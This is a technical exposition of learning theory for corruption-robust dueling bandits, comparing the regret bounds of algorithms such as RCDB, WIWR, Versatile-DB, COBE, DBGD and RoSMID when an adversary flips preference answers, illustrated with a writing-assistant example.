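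A threshold of 10√T covers 1% of the answers and raises the bound to 110,000, which is eleven times the unprotected level and 5.5 times the bound for a threshold of √T. Both thresholds give the same rate in T, so they look equally good if constants are ignored. The rate changes only if the threshold grows faster than √T. With C̄ = T^(3/4), or about 31,600 reversed answers, the bound is about 326,000 and grows like T^(3/4).

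If corruption exceeds the threshold, the guarantee ends abruptly because RCDB's allowance for uncertainty about the best option may be too small for the algorithm ever to show that option. The error then persists because RCDB gets no new comparisons involving that option.

The learner may not be able to tell from the answers that this has happened. In the hard example, a learner facing the adversary sees the same record it would see if the answers were honest and a different option were best. The threshold therefore has to come from outside knowledge, such as an audit of how often annotators make mistakes.

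### A penalty that grows with C

Bogunovic and colleagues take a more gradual approach for a fixed, finite set of options with observed values. Without knowing C, their algorithm has regret of order

√(dT log K) + d^1.5·C + C²,

up to logarithms, where K is the number of options.

The algorithm works in phases of doubling length and drops options whose estimates fall too far behind the leader's. The margin for dropping an option includes an allowance for corruption, which is largest in the early phases and later halves with each phase. An adversary with budget C can get the best option dropped only once this allowance is below C. Ignoring factors of d, the allowance falls below C when a phase lasts about T/C rounds, and in a phase that long the adversary can shift an average by only about C²/T. Some remaining option is therefore at most about C²/T worse than the best, so the extra loss over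 T rounds is of order C².

The proof covers only small amounts of corruption. It requires C to be at most √T / (4d(log log d + 18) log T), which is about 0.1 for d = 10 and a million rounds. Bogunovic and colleagues note that the bound holds for any C if its last term is increased to C²d²(log T)².

Wang and colleagues obtain a similar bound for K separate options, √(KT) + KC² up to logarithms, and call the C² term tight. They prove that if regret is at most of order T^γ + C^β for every C, with γ between ½ and 1, then β must be at least 1/γ. This follows from the impossibility theorem, because corruption of order T^γ can force regret of order T on an algorithm whose regret without corruption is T^γ. At that level of corruption, C^β is T^(γβ), which must be at least T. The smallest possible corruption term is therefore C² for γ = ½ and C^(4/3) for γ = ¾.

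The argument restricts the bound only at C = T^γ, where regret becomes linear, so it doesn't show that an algorithm must have regret of order C² at lower levels of corruption. If the threshold of He and colleagues is set at √T, regret stays of order d√T for every C up to √T. With C = 300, d = 10 and a million rounds, C² is 90,000, while the threshold bound is 20,000. Bogunovic and colleagues had left open whether the C² term was necessary for C between T^(1/4) and √T. The threshold method shows that it isn't, at least when d is fixed. The C² term is tight only for bounds that must take the form of a power of C.

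### In what sense the threshold is optimal

He and colleagues call their algorithm optimal among algorithms whose worst-case clean regret is at most R. If the threshold is R/d, their algorithm belongs to this class, up to logarithms, and its regret stays of order R as long as C is at most R/d. By the impossibility theorem, corruption of order R/d is enough to make any agnostic algorithm in the class incur regret proportional to T, so no member of the class can tolerate corruption of a higher order.

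This result doesn't determine which class to choose. He and colleagues point out that an algorithm with clean regret of order T^(3/4) may keep its regret sublinear at levels of corruption where an algorithm with the best clean regret does not. Di and colleagues base their claim of optimality on a threshold of order √T, which is the right choice for someone who insists on clean regret of order d√T. Someone who expects 1% of a million answers to be wrong would do better with a threshold of 10,000, even though the guarantee is then worse when all answers are honest.

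The two results also match only up to constant factors. With the link σ(x) = ½ + x and a threshold of 1,000, RCDB guarantees regret of at most 20,000 for up to 1,000 reversed answers. The duel version of the attack needs about 8,900 reversals against an algorithm whose regret without corruption is 20,000. Neither result covers the range between 1,000 and 8,900 reversals.

With a flatter link, σ(x) = ½ + κx, these two figures stay the same. RCDB's guarantee is 1/κ times as large, so the learner may try the neglected option 1/κ times as often, but hiding each try takes only κ times as many flips. Under the logistic link the two effects don't cancel, because the attack uses near-ties, where the slope is about ¼, while RCDB's guarantee depends on the smallest slope in the range. For utilities between −1 and 1, where 1/κ is 9.5, the attack needs about 21,000 flips if RCDB's clean regret is as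 large as its guarantee allows. For wider ranges the required number soon exceeds T, and the theorem then doesn't establish whether a threshold of √T is the best possible.

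## Unknown corruption fixed before each choice

The attack in the previous section needs little corruption only when the adversary is strong. A weak adversary commits before it knows the choice, so it has to prepare corruption for the neglected option in every round. Hiding an option then takes so much corruption that an algorithm that chooses at random can keep the extra regret proportional to C without knowing C.

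### The price of hiding a pair

Suppose draft A beats draft B with probability 0.6, but the writing assistant currently ranks B higher. In each round it compares the two with probability q = 0.01 and otherwise shows B twice. To hide A's advantage, the adversary has to make each draft equally likely to win every duel between A and B, which requires reversing 10% of the results on average.

Over a million rounds the assistant compares the two drafts about 10,000 times, so a strong adversary needs about 1,000 flips. A weak adversary has to spread flips for this pair across all million rounds, which takes 100,000 flips, 99% of them on duels that never take place. In both cases, each round that shows B twice adds 0.2 to the dueling regret, and the total is about 199,000 if the assistant keeps favoring B throughout. The strong adversary therefore causes about 199 units of regret per flip and the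 weak one about 2. With q = 0.001, the strong adversary's figure rises to about 2,000, while the weak adversary's stays at 2.

*Attack and Defense on Dueling Bandits* (2025) describes the same waste from the attacker's side. It criticizes earlier attack models because their flips often hit pairs that the learner doesn't show, and it proposes an attack that acts after the learner chooses. An attacker who can wait for the choice therefore has good reason to wait. The guarantees below apply to attackers who must act before the learner chooses.

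Fixing the flips in advance also limits how far an adversary can distort the learner's estimates. In N rounds, the learner compares A and B about qN times. If a weak adversary fixes C flips in advance, about qC of them land on those comparisons, so the corrupted share of the answers is at most about C/N, however small q is. A strong adversary can put all C flips on those comparisons, which raises the share to C/(qN). With C = 1,000 and N = 100,000, a weak adversary can shift the observed winning rate by about 0.01, which is too little to hide a margin of 0.1, while a strong adversary can reverse any 1,000 comparisons it chooses.

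A learner can therefore cope with a weak adversary without knowing C, but it has to keep trying every option at random and base its estimates on longer and longer stretches of rounds. Agarwal and colleagues show that a weak adversary can still force regret of order C, even when there are only two options.

### WIWR: an anchor that any option can replace

Winner Isolation With Recourse (WIWR), by Agarwal and colleagues, was the first agnostic algorithm for duels. It builds on a 2019 method for ordinary bandits by Anupam Gupta and colleagues, which never permanently drops an option.

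Unlike in ordinary bandits, a choice in a duel can add regret without helping to identify the best option. This happens when preferences can run in a cycle and the duel compares two inferior options. WIWR therefore always compares its current favorite, called the anchor, with a second option drawn at random. The chance of drawing an option is proportional to 1/gap², where the gap estimates how far the option's winning rate against the anchor falls below ½. WIWR draws an option with an estimated gap of 0.1 sixteen times as often as one with a gap of 0.4, but it keeps drawing both.

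The algorithm works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last, and estimates the gaps only from the most recent epoch. Corruption in an early epoch stops affecting the estimates once a longer epoch has replaced it. The anchor can change at any time, because a challenger replaces it as soon as the challenger has won a majority of all their duels so far.

To see how well this rule recovers from mistakes, suppose the best option beats a rival with probability ½ + Δ. After n uncorrupted duels it leads by about 2Δn wins, and each flip reduces the lead by 2. C flips can therefore erase the lead only while n is below about C/Δ, though chance alone could erase it during roughly another 1/Δ² duels. Each of these duels may leave a wrong option as anchor until the best option is next drawn, which takes about K rounds on average once the epochs are long enough. In total, a wrong anchor is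 in place for about KC/Δ rounds.

During those rounds the algorithm measures every other option against the wrong rival. The proof treats these results as further corruption, which can distort the gap estimates of all K options, and this brings in another factor of K. With high probability, the regret is at most of order

K²C/Δ + Σ (K²/Δᵢ²)·log(K/Δᵢ) + Σ log T/Δᵢ,

up to smaller logarithmic factors. The sums run over the inferior options, Δᵢ is the margin by which the best option beats option i, and Δ is the smallest of these margins. C counts only flips on pairs that include the best option. For K = 10, Δ = 0.05 and C = 100, the three steps of the argument give 2,000 duels, 20,000 rounds and a corruption term of 200,000.

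The constants are also large. With ten options, a million rounds and a failure probability of 5%, the published settings make the first epoch nearly 1.3 million rounds long, so WIWR would draw the anchor's opponents uniformly for the whole run and never use its gap estimates.

### Versatile-DB: one duel, two bandit learners

Saha and Gaillard found a much better bound with a simpler algorithm, Versatile-DB, which treats each duel as a game between two ordinary bandit learners. Each learner picks one of the two options and receives a loss of 1 if its option loses the duel and 0 if it wins.

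The two learners' regrets add up exactly to the dueling regret. Suppose one learner shows a, the other shows b, and the best option is a*. The first learner's regret is the probability that a loses to b minus the probability that a* would have lost to b. The second learner's regret has the same form with a and b exchanged. One of the two options always loses, so the first parts add up to 1, and the total is

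1 − P(b beats a*) − P(a beats a*) = P(a* beats a) + P(a* beats b) − 1.

In the first round of the earlier regret example, the assistant showed B and C, but A was best. Under the logistic link, the learner that picked B has a regret of 0.109 and the one that picked C has a regret of 0.245. These add up to 0.354, the dueling regret in the table.

Ailon and colleagues had used such a reduction for preferences that come from utilities. Saha and Gaillard show that it also gives logarithmic regret when the only assumption is that a Condorcet winner exists. Each learner's losses depend on the other's choices, which change as the other learns, so an algorithm designed for fixed average losses can fail. Versatile-DB instead uses a bandit algorithm by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin that works for any sequence of losses and does especially well if one option is consistently best.

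#### The regularized update

Each learner keeps an estimate F(k) of the total loss that option k would have suffered so far. It sees a loss only for the option it shows, so it divides that loss by the probability of having shown it, which makes the estimate right on average. It then chooses the probabilities p(k) for the next round by minimizing

Σ p(k)·F(k) − b√t·Σ √p(k),

where b is a constant. The first sum favors options with low losses. The second is the regularizer, which spreads the probability over all options. The solution is

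p(k) = b²t / (4(F(k) − x)²),

with x chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. No option ever gets probability zero. If option k loses to the best one by a margin of Δ, its estimated loss is about Δt higher after t rounds, so p(k) is about 1/(Δ²t), up to a constant. For Δ = 0.05 that is 0.4% in round 100,000. Added up over T rounds, the learner shows the option about log T/Δ² times, and each time adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about log T/Δ.

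#### Why the regret bounds itself

The proof combines an upper and a lower bound on the corrupted regret, R̃, which uses the preferences after corruption. Here R̃ is the average over the two learners. Without constants and smaller terms, the general guarantee of the bandit algorithm is

R̃ ≤ Σ √(p/t),

where the sum covers all rounds and all inferior options. With honest answers, the regret would be exactly Σ pΔ, because the learner loses Δ whenever it shows an inferior option. Corruption can lower this by at most C, so

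R̃ ≥ Σ pΔ − C.

Doubling the upper bound and subtracting the lower one gives

R̃ ≤ Σ (2√(p/t) − pΔ) + C.

For any p, each term in the sum is at most 1/(Δt), so summing over the rounds gives about (log T)/Δ for each inferior option. Hence R̃ is at most Σ (log T)/Δᵢ + C, and converting it to true regret adds another C. The argument bounds the regret in terms of itself, and C appears only in the proof, so the algorithm can run without it.

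Flips between two inferior options don't count in this bound either. Such a flip helps one learner exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the two effects cancel in the sum of their losses.

For weak adversaries, this result settles the order of the corruption term at C, since Agarwal and colleagues had proved the matching lower bound. They had also asked whether the factor 1/Δ in WIWR's corruption term is unavoidable, and this result shows that it can be avoided, at least for expected regret.

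A small Δ still makes log T/Δ large, but the algorithm also has a bound that doesn't depend on Δ. Its corrupted regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 for any sequence of preferences, so its true regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 + C. This has the same form as the bounds for a known budget.

The proof applies to a strong adversary only if C also counts all the corruption the adversary would have applied to the pairs that weren't shown. There is no such guarantee if C counts only the flips the adversary actually makes, because it can save them for rounds in which the learner divides by a small p.

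### The two guarantees compared

The table compares the bounds for ten options, a million rounds and a margin of 0.05 between the best option and each of the others. The last column doubles Saha and Gaillard's figures because they average the two shortfalls in a round instead of adding them.

| Flips involving the best option, C | WIWR, corruption term | WIWR, all terms | Versatile-DB, all terms | Versatile-DB with published constants |
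|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,910,000 | 2,500 | 24,400 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 2,110,000 | 2,600 | 24,800 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 3,910,000 | 3,500 | 28,400 |
| 10,000 | 20,000,000 | 21,900,000 | 12,500 | 64,400 |

Regret can't exceed 0.1 per round here, or 100,000 in total. WIWR's bound exceeds that total in every row, even with honest answers, because its middle term alone is 1.9 million. That term doesn't grow with T, so the bound becomes informative in longer runs, after about 19 million rounds if C is zero. Versatile-DB's bound is informative in every row, even with its constants included.

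The comparison slightly favors Versatile-DB, because its bound covers only the expected regret and an individual run can do worse. WIWR's bound holds with high probability. Saha and Gaillard point to a result by Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang that partly explains this difference. It shows that no bandit algorithm can have optimal high-probability bounds for both fixed and arbitrary losses, and that some extra logarithmic factors are unavoidable.

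### Turning a known budget into an unknown one

Both algorithms treat the options as unrelated, so they can't use features such as length and formality. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) describes COBE (corruption-robustness through balancing and elimination), a general way to turn an algorithm that needs to know C into one that doesn't, when the learner observes values instead of comparisons.

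COBE runs several copies of the known-budget algorithm, called base learners, each with a different guess for C. The guesses start at about √T and double from there. In each round, COBE picks one base learner at random, with lower probability for higher guesses. A base learner that is picked in one sixteenth of the rounds receives about one sixteenth of a weak adversary's corruption, so it can use a correspondingly lower tolerance.

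The table shows the first five base learners for a million rounds, with the corruption each would receive if C were 5,000. It leaves out small safety margins.

| Guess for C | Share of rounds | Tolerance needed if the guess is right | Corruption received if C = 5,000 | Is the guess high enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 512 | 2,500 | No |
| 2,048 | 1/4 | 512 | 1,250 | No |
| 4,096 | 1/8 | 512 | 625 | No |
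| 8,192 | 1/16 | 512 | 313 | Yes |
| 16,384 | 1/32 | 512 | 156 | Yes |

All base learners have the same tolerance, so none of them incurs much more regret than the others. Not knowing C therefore increases regret by only logarithmic factors.

COBE still has to detect guesses that are too low. To estimate what each base learner would have earned by acting in every round, it divides the learner's total observed reward by its share of the rounds. Suppose that after 160,000 rounds, the base learner with the lowest guess has earned 40,000 in 80,000 rounds, and the one with a guess of 8,192 has earned 6,000 in 10,000 rounds. Their scaled totals are 80,000 and 96,000. If a base learner's scaled total is below that of one with a higher guess by more than its permitted regret and chance can explain, COBE discards the lowest guess and restarts with the rest.

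Wei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the test never discards a guess that is high enough. A guess that is too low may survive, but only while its base learner collects nearly as much reward as those with high enough guesses, so it adds little regret. If the regret for known C has the form √T + C, where the terms may include factors that depend on the problem's size, COBE achieves the same form for unknown C, up to logarithmic factors.

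The test's constants make its allowance for chance large. In the example, the allowance for chance alone would be about 52,000, so a difference of 16,000 wouldn't trigger the test. For runs of this length, the theorem only describes rates.

#### What goes wrong with a strong adversary

COBE depends on the adversary fixing its corruption before COBE randomly picks a base learner. In the table, a weak adversary has to use more than 8,192 units before the fourth base learner receives more than it can tolerate. A strong adversary sees the chosen option, which may reveal which base learner is acting. It could then corrupt only the fourth learner's rounds and exceed its tolerance with 513 units. Kim and colleagues give this timing requirement as one reason COBE doesn't remove the need to know C in their setting. The other reason is that the budget in COBE's guarantee has to count each round's largest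 corruption over all options.

When these conditions hold, the gain over a fixed tolerance threshold is considerable. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) applies a refined version of COBE to linear utility with observed values, using copies of an algorithm that gradually drops options as base learners. If the linear model is exact, the regret over a single epoch of T rounds is of order d√T + d^1.5·C. Ignoring constants, this is about 168,000 for d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and C = 5,000. The √T threshold from the previous section gives no guarantee at this level of corruption.

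#### Why COBE doesn't yet work for duels

RCDB's known-budget bound has the right form for a base learner, d√T + dC apart from κ, but COBE compares base learners by the rewards they collect, and a duel doesn't produce such a reward. If one base learner shows the best draft twice and another shows the worst draft twice, the first draft shown wins half the time in both cases. Their scaled totals would be equal, so COBE couldn't use them to rule out either learner's guess of C.

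Two base learners could each supply one draft, so that the duel compares the learners directly. This would need a new proof, because each base learner would learn from duels that another learner partly chose. Wei and colleagues cover only observed rewards, and Kim and colleagues list online learning from adversarially flipped preference labels as future work.

### Limits of the available methods

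For duels, the agnostic guarantees against weak adversaries cover a finite number of separate options. Versatile-DB's regret without corruption grows like √(KT), which is 100,000 before constants for K = 10,000 letter templates and T = 1,000,000 rounds. For an algorithm that used d = 10 features, the corresponding factor d√T would be 10,000.

Both duel algorithms also need a Condorcet winner. Agarwal and colleagues leave open what happens under other definitions of the best option, which apply even when preferences form a cycle. The logarithmic bound for Versatile-DB further requires the winner to be unique. If two drafts tie for best, only the guarantee of order √(KT) + C remains.

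Running time is a smaller concern for Versatile-DB, which has to solve for x numerically in every round. For linear utility, running time can be decisive. If the options change from round to round, the version of COBE that Wei et al. propose to make the corruption term proportional to C has no efficient implementation. He et al. list its regret as d^4.5·√T + d⁴C. With ten features and a million rounds, the first term is about 32 million. The efficient version replaces C with √(T × Σc²), where c is each round's largest corruption, so over the same million rounds, 1,000 corruptions of size 1 count as about 31,600.

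*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) reduces the corruption term of the ordinary-bandit method behind WIWR from KC to C, without solving an optimization problem in each round. In the original method, each epoch's length depends on the estimated gaps, so an adversary can corrupt one epoch to make the next one longer. Hu and Chen fix the lengths in advance and give the spare rounds to the option that looks best. WIWR has the same weakness as the original method, since its epochs can vary in length by a factor of K. Fixed lengths might therefore improve its bound too, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for the best option to become the anchor again. Hu and Chen extend their method to several other bandit problems, but not to duels.

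The self-bounding argument relies on a smallest margin Δ, which is a problem when the options form a continuous range, because some options are then usually arbitrarily close to the best one. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) studies this case for linear utility with observed losses. Its regret bound has a corruption term of order √C, up to logarithms, if the loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from the best option. Like the √C term in Zimmert and Seldin's bound, this term applies to corrupted regret.

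Without that condition, a √C term is not always possible. Zhao and Tan construct a problem with two features on which, with corruption of about √T, every algorithm has regret of at least order C^(2/3). Strongly concave utility doesn't meet their condition either, because the loss near a smooth peak rises only with the square of the distance from it. Their results haven't been extended to comparisons.

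## Unknown corruption over a continuous range of options

Versatile-DB keeps a probability for every option, so it cannot run on a continuous range of options. Gradient methods can, because they keep only a current option and adjust it slightly after each comparison. They never rule an option out, so they can also recover once corruption stops. Cheng and colleagues analyzed two gradient methods for unknown corruption. Neither requires C as an input, but the user must choose before the run how much regret to accept on uncorrupted comparisons in exchange for more tolerance of corruption.

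### Dueling bandit gradient descent

The simpler method is dueling bandit gradient descent (DBGD), which Yue and Joachims used in 2009 to obtain their T^(3/4) bound. Suppose the writing assistant has one dial for formality, running from 0 to 1. Each round has two steps.

1. The assistant shows the current setting a and a neighbor, which is a + δ or a − δ with probability ½ each. If the neighbor would fall outside the range, the nearest end of the range takes its place.
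2. If the user picks the neighbor, the assistant moves the dial toward it by a fixed step. Otherwise the dial stays where it is.

With d dials, the neighbor lies at distance δ in a random direction. The step is proportional to 1/√T, so with a million rounds it is about 0.001 on this dial.

A single answer contains very little information. If utility rises by 1 from one end of the dial to the other and δ is 0.032, the better neighbor wins 50.8% of the time under the logistic link and the worse one 49.2%. On average, the dial moves 0.008 of a step in the right direction per round. The method works because this small average movement adds up over many rounds, while the random movements mostly cancel.

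Like RoSMID, DBGD uses these answers to estimate the gradient of the winning probability, smoothed over distances up to δ. It multiplies each answer by d/δ and keeps δ fixed for the whole run.

### How errors reach the gradient

The bias has the same form as for RoSMID, with δ as the comparison distance. If L is again the steepest slope of the link function, a utility shift c biases the estimated gradient by at most

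dL|c|/δ.

Over the whole run the biases add up to at most dLC/δ.

Only errors that depend on the direction cause much bias. If a user overrates every new setting by the same amount, both neighbors' chances of being preferred rise about equally, and the two effects nearly cancel in the average. The budget C still includes these errors, so the bound can overstate the regret from habits like a taste for novelty.

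Errors that favor one side are much worse. Suppose the dial has reached the best setting, 1, but the user's errors now make the left neighbor look a full unit better than the current setting and the right neighbor a full unit worse. The dial moves left by about 0.23 of a step per round and reaches 0 after roughly 4,300 rounds, which requires about 4,500 units of corruption. Once the user answers honestly again, the dial moves back by only 0.008 of a step per round, so it takes about 127,000 rounds to return. During the return, each of the two options shown falls short of the best by ½ on average, so the utility regret is also about 127,000, or 28 for every unit of corruption.

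### Choosing the distance

As in their analysis of RoSMID, Cheng and colleagues split the regret of DBGD into the regret of decision and the harm from the bias. Without constants, the sum is at most

d√T/δ + δT + dC/δ.

The first term comes from the randomness of the answers, which the estimate magnifies by d/δ. The second is the loss from showing neighbors at distance δ and from smoothing the slope over that distance. The third multiplies the total bias by the largest possible distance between the current setting and the best one.

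Now let δ be √d·T^(−α). The three terms become

√d × (T^(½+α) + T^(1−α) + T^α·C).

As long as α is at most ¼, the first term is no larger than the second, which leaves a regret bound of order

√d × (T^(1−α) + T^α·C)

for any concave utility that changes at a bounded rate. Raising α above ¼ would increase both the noise term and the corruption term, so there is no reason to do it. At α = ¼ the bound without corruption is the classical T^(3/4). A smaller α means comparing settings that are further apart, which costs more when answers are honest but makes each error less harmful.

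### The bound for strongly concave utility

The second method is Kumagai's noisy comparison-based stochastic mirror descent (NC-SMD). Cheng and colleagues analyze it under that name in the 2024 version of their paper and call the adjusted method RoSMID in the published version. Because the learning rate η can't depend on ρ when ρ is unknown, they set η to about T^(−α)/d, for some α between ½ and 1.

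The regret of decision is then of order d·T^α, up to logarithms. Its other part, d²ηT, is of order d·T^(1−α), which is no larger because α is at least ½. The comparison distance r again shrinks roughly like 1/√(ηt), so by the end of the run a shift c biases the gradient by up to about √d·T^((1−α)/2)·|c|. Cheng and colleagues multiply this by the width of the range, since without fading errors they can't use the step that refined the bound for known ρ. The result is a regret bound of order

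d·T^α + √d·T^((1−α)/2)·C + dC,

up to logarithms. The last term covers the part of the bias that doesn't grow as r shrinks.

The table shows both bounds for a million rounds, omitting constants, logarithms and factors of d. The third column gives the order of magnitude of corruption at which the corruption term reaches T and the bound becomes trivial.

| Method | α | Bound becomes uninformative near | Bound for C = 0 | Bound for C = 10,000 |
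|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBGD, concave utility | 1/4 | T^(3/4) = 31,600 | 31,600 | 348,000 |
| DBGD, concave utility | 1/6 | T^(5/6) = 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| RoSMID, strongly concave utility | 1/2 | T^(3/4) = 31,600 | 1,000 | 327,000 |
| RoSMID, strongly concave utility | 3/4 | T^(7/8) = 178,000 | 31,600 | 97,900 |

For each method, the value of α that gives the lower bound when answers are honest gives the higher bound at C = 10,000. Strong concavity helps most when no answers are corrupted. In that case, RoSMID at α = ½ has a bound of 1,000, compared with 31,600 for DBGD at α = ¼, but the two have the same corruption term. By the end of the run, both methods compare settings about 0.03 apart, so an error does the same damage in either.

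Constants also matter here. For a dial from −1 to 1, a utility whose slope never exceeds 1 and a logistic link, the constants in the 2024 proof give DBGD a bound at α = ¼ of about 163,000 for honest answers and about 566,000 for C = 10,000. Dueling regret can't exceed about 762,000 in this example, so the bound for C = 10,000 rules out very little.

Both bounds grow in proportion to C, with no threshold beyond which the guarantee fails. RCDB with a fixed tolerance loses its guarantee when C exceeds that tolerance, because it may then stop showing the best option altogether. For linear utility, however, RCDB is far better within its tolerance. With a tolerance of T^(3/4), its bound is about 32,600 for every C up to 31,600, again ignoring d, κ and constants. DBGD is useful when the form of the utility is unknown.

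### What robustness costs when answers are honest

Cheng and colleagues prove that, for these two methods, more protection worsens the regret itself and not only its upper bound. DBGD has clean regret of at least order T^(1−α) for some linear utility, and RoSMID has clean regret of at least order T^α for some strongly concave utility.

The argument is by contradiction. If DBGD's clean regret were much lower than T^(1−α), it would rarely show options that look bad, so an adversary could use little corruption to hide that one of them had become the best. DBGD would then have linear regret at a level of corruption where its guarantee is sublinear. The 2024 version uses different sets of options for the two scenarios it compares, which leaves a gap in the proof because the learner can see which options are available. A single adjustable parameter can repair the argument.

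Suppose the options are dial settings from 0 to 1. In the first world, setting x has utility −x/2, so 0 is the best setting, and nothing is corrupted. In the second world, setting x has utility x/2, so 1 is the best setting, but the adversary shifts the perceived difference between a and b by −(a − b). The user then behaves exactly as in the first world, and so does the learner. A round that shows a and b adds (a + b)/2 to the regret in the first world and requires |a − b| units of corruption in the second, which is at most a + b. If the learner's expected regret over T rounds is R in the first world, the adversary needs at most 2R units of corruption in expectation, and the learner's expected regret in the second world is T − R.

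DBGD's guarantee rules out linear regret unless the corruption C is at least of order T^(1−α). The attack causes linear regret with only 2R corruption on average, so R must also be at least of that order.

The same conclusion follows from the way DBGD explores. In the first world, the neighbor lies above the current setting in half of all rounds and is then at least δ away from 0. In those rounds it falls short of the best setting by at least δ/2, so the average loss is at least δ/4 per round, whatever the current setting. With δ = T^(−1/4), the total is at least about 7,900 over a million rounds. DBGD cannot avoid this loss by learning, because it keeps comparing at distance δ after it has found the best setting.

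These lower bounds apply to DBGD and RoSMID, not to every algorithm. Algorithms for linear utility reach regret of about √T on the same problem, where DBGD can't do better than T^(3/4). The attack works against any agnostic algorithm, but it shows only that no such algorithm can have both low clean regret and high tolerance to corruption on linear problems, not that clean regret must be high.

Raising RCDB's tolerance worsens its guarantee, but Cheng and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the algorithm must actually do worse on honest answers. The gradient methods must do worse on honest answers when their tolerance is raised. He and colleagues (2022) had already proved a link between clean regret and tolerance for all agnostic algorithms with linear utility, although Cheng and colleagues describe their analysis as the first formal one of such a trade-off in online learning. Their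 new contribution is a family of algorithms that can be set anywhere along the trade-off.

### Why curvature makes hiding expensive

RoSMID at α = ½ seems to contradict that theorem. On linear problems, the theorem implies that corruption of order √T is enough to defeat any agnostic algorithm with clean regret of that order. RoSMID's clean regret is about √T, yet its regret stays sublinear for any C that grows more slowly than T^(3/4). In a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 31,600.

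The shape of the utility near its peak explains this. If the assistant has found the best setting of a smooth, strongly concave utility, comparing it with a setting at distance r adds regret of only about r². If the best setting is somewhere else, the utility has a slope at the current setting, so the utilities of the two options differ by an amount proportional to r. To hide this difference, the adversary must introduce an error proportional to r, which is much larger than r² when r is small.

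The table follows RoSMID at α = ½ over a million rounds, with r = 1 for the first 1,000 rounds and r = √(1,000/t) after that. It omits the algorithm's constants. The clean loss is the neighbor's loss when the current setting is already the best and utility is −½a².

| Round | Distance r | Clean loss, ½r² | Error that hides a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
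| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.0005 | 0.032 |
| Total over all rounds | | about 4,000 | about 62,000 |

The losses add up to order √T·log T and the errors to order T^(3/4). If utility were linear and the best setting were at the end of the range, the learner would lose an amount proportional to r on each comparison, so the loss from exploring would be about as large as the corruption needed to hide the result. This is the situation in the proof by He and colleagues, where the learner loses a fixed amount each time it tries a lesser option and the adversary needs a similar amount of corruption to disguise that option.

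This advantage requires more than a continuous range of options. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) studies learners who observe values and know only that nearby options have similar values. It proves that a strong adversary can force linear regret with probability at least ½, using corruption of the same order as the clean regret. Without concavity, a high peak may lie in a region that the learner seldom visits, and comparisons elsewhere don't reveal it.

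The peak also has to be smooth. If utility has a sharp peak, like −|a|, moving a distance r from the best setting lowers utility by r instead of r². Sharp peaks make learning harder even when the answers are honest. For strongly concave utility, Lu and colleagues prove a rate of about √T with smoothness and a worse rate of about T^(2/3) without it.

### A limit for every agnostic algorithm

Curvature in the utility means the adversary needs more corruption, but it doesn't prevent the attack. Let the dial run from −1 to 1, and let the utility of setting a be −½a² in the first world and ½a − ½a² in the second, so the best settings are 0 and ½, respectively. In the second world, the adversary shifts the perceived difference between a and b by −½(a − b), which makes the answers look the same as in the first.

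If the learner's clean regret is R, then R is half the sum of a² + b² over all rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of |a| + |b| is at most 2√(TR). The adversary pays at most half of that, so the attack takes at most √(TR) units of corruption on average. The learner's regret in the second world is at least

T/4 − √(TR)

on average, because its settings stay close to 0.

For R = 1,000 and a million rounds, √(TR) is about 31,600. By Markov's inequality, a budget of twice that is enough in at least half of runs, and in those runs the learner loses at least 187,000. The published paper by Cheng and colleagues has a similar lemma, which shows that corruption of order T^((1+α)/2) can make the regret linear for any algorithm with clean regret of order T^α.

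RoSMID's guarantee becomes uninformative at this same level of corruption. Therefore, in terms of the dependence on T, no agnostic algorithm with the same clean regret can tolerate a higher order of corruption from a strong adversary. The match also gives the lower bound on RoSMID's clean regret R, because if R were much smaller than T^α, the attack would succeed with less corruption than RoSMID provably tolerates.

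### Is √T + C possible?

For strongly concave utility and errors at any time, Cheng and colleagues leave open a bound of √T + C, written here in terms of C and without d. Whether it can be achieved depends on whether the algorithm may know the total corruption, which they don't specify.

No algorithm can achieve regret of order √T + C against a strong adversary without knowing C. Such an algorithm would have regret of order √T without corruption, so corruption of order T^(3/4) could make its regret linear in T. This contradicts the √T + C bound, which is only of order T^(3/4) at that level of corruption.

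The bound already fails at lower levels of corruption. Suppose the adversary hides a best setting at a smaller distance θ from 0 instead of ½. The attack then takes corruption of order θ√(TR) and causes regret of order θ²T. Eliminating θ gives a regret of order

C²/R

for C between about R and √(TR). If R is of order √T and C is T^0.6, the learner loses about T^0.7, more than the T^0.6 that √T + C would allow. RoSMID's bound at this level is T^0.85, so there is still room for a better agnostic algorithm.

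If the learner knows C, the question remains open. The adversary's trick no longer rules out √T + C, because the learner can explore more widely when it expects more corruption. With the best choice of α for a given C, RoSMID's bound is of order

√T + T^(1/3)·C^(2/3) + C,

again without d and logarithms. For C = √T this is T^(2/3), or 10,000 over a million rounds, while √T + C is 2,000. The known lower bounds don't exclude the smaller figure.

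In October 2026, Di and Gu answered the question for a related problem, with linear utility, observed values and known C. They showed that their method for this problem also works for any closed and bounded set of options, with regret of order d√T + dC, up to logarithms. The result doesn't carry over to strongly concave utility, because linear utility has no curvature.

### Errors fixed in advance

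Both negative results leave open what is possible against a weak adversary. For DBGD and RoSMID, it makes little difference whether the adversary moves before or after the learner. An adversary who knows the earlier answers can work out the current setting and the comparison distance, so only the direction is random. It can prepare small errors for the few pairs that might come up, and therefore needs about as much corruption to hide the truth as a strong adversary would.

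Another learner could occasionally compare settings that are far apart. As with separate options, a weak adversary needs much more corruption than a strong one to disguise these rare comparisons. In the two-world example, the shift between the two ends of the dial is a full unit, so a weak adversary that prepared for every pair would use T units of corruption instead of about T^(3/4).

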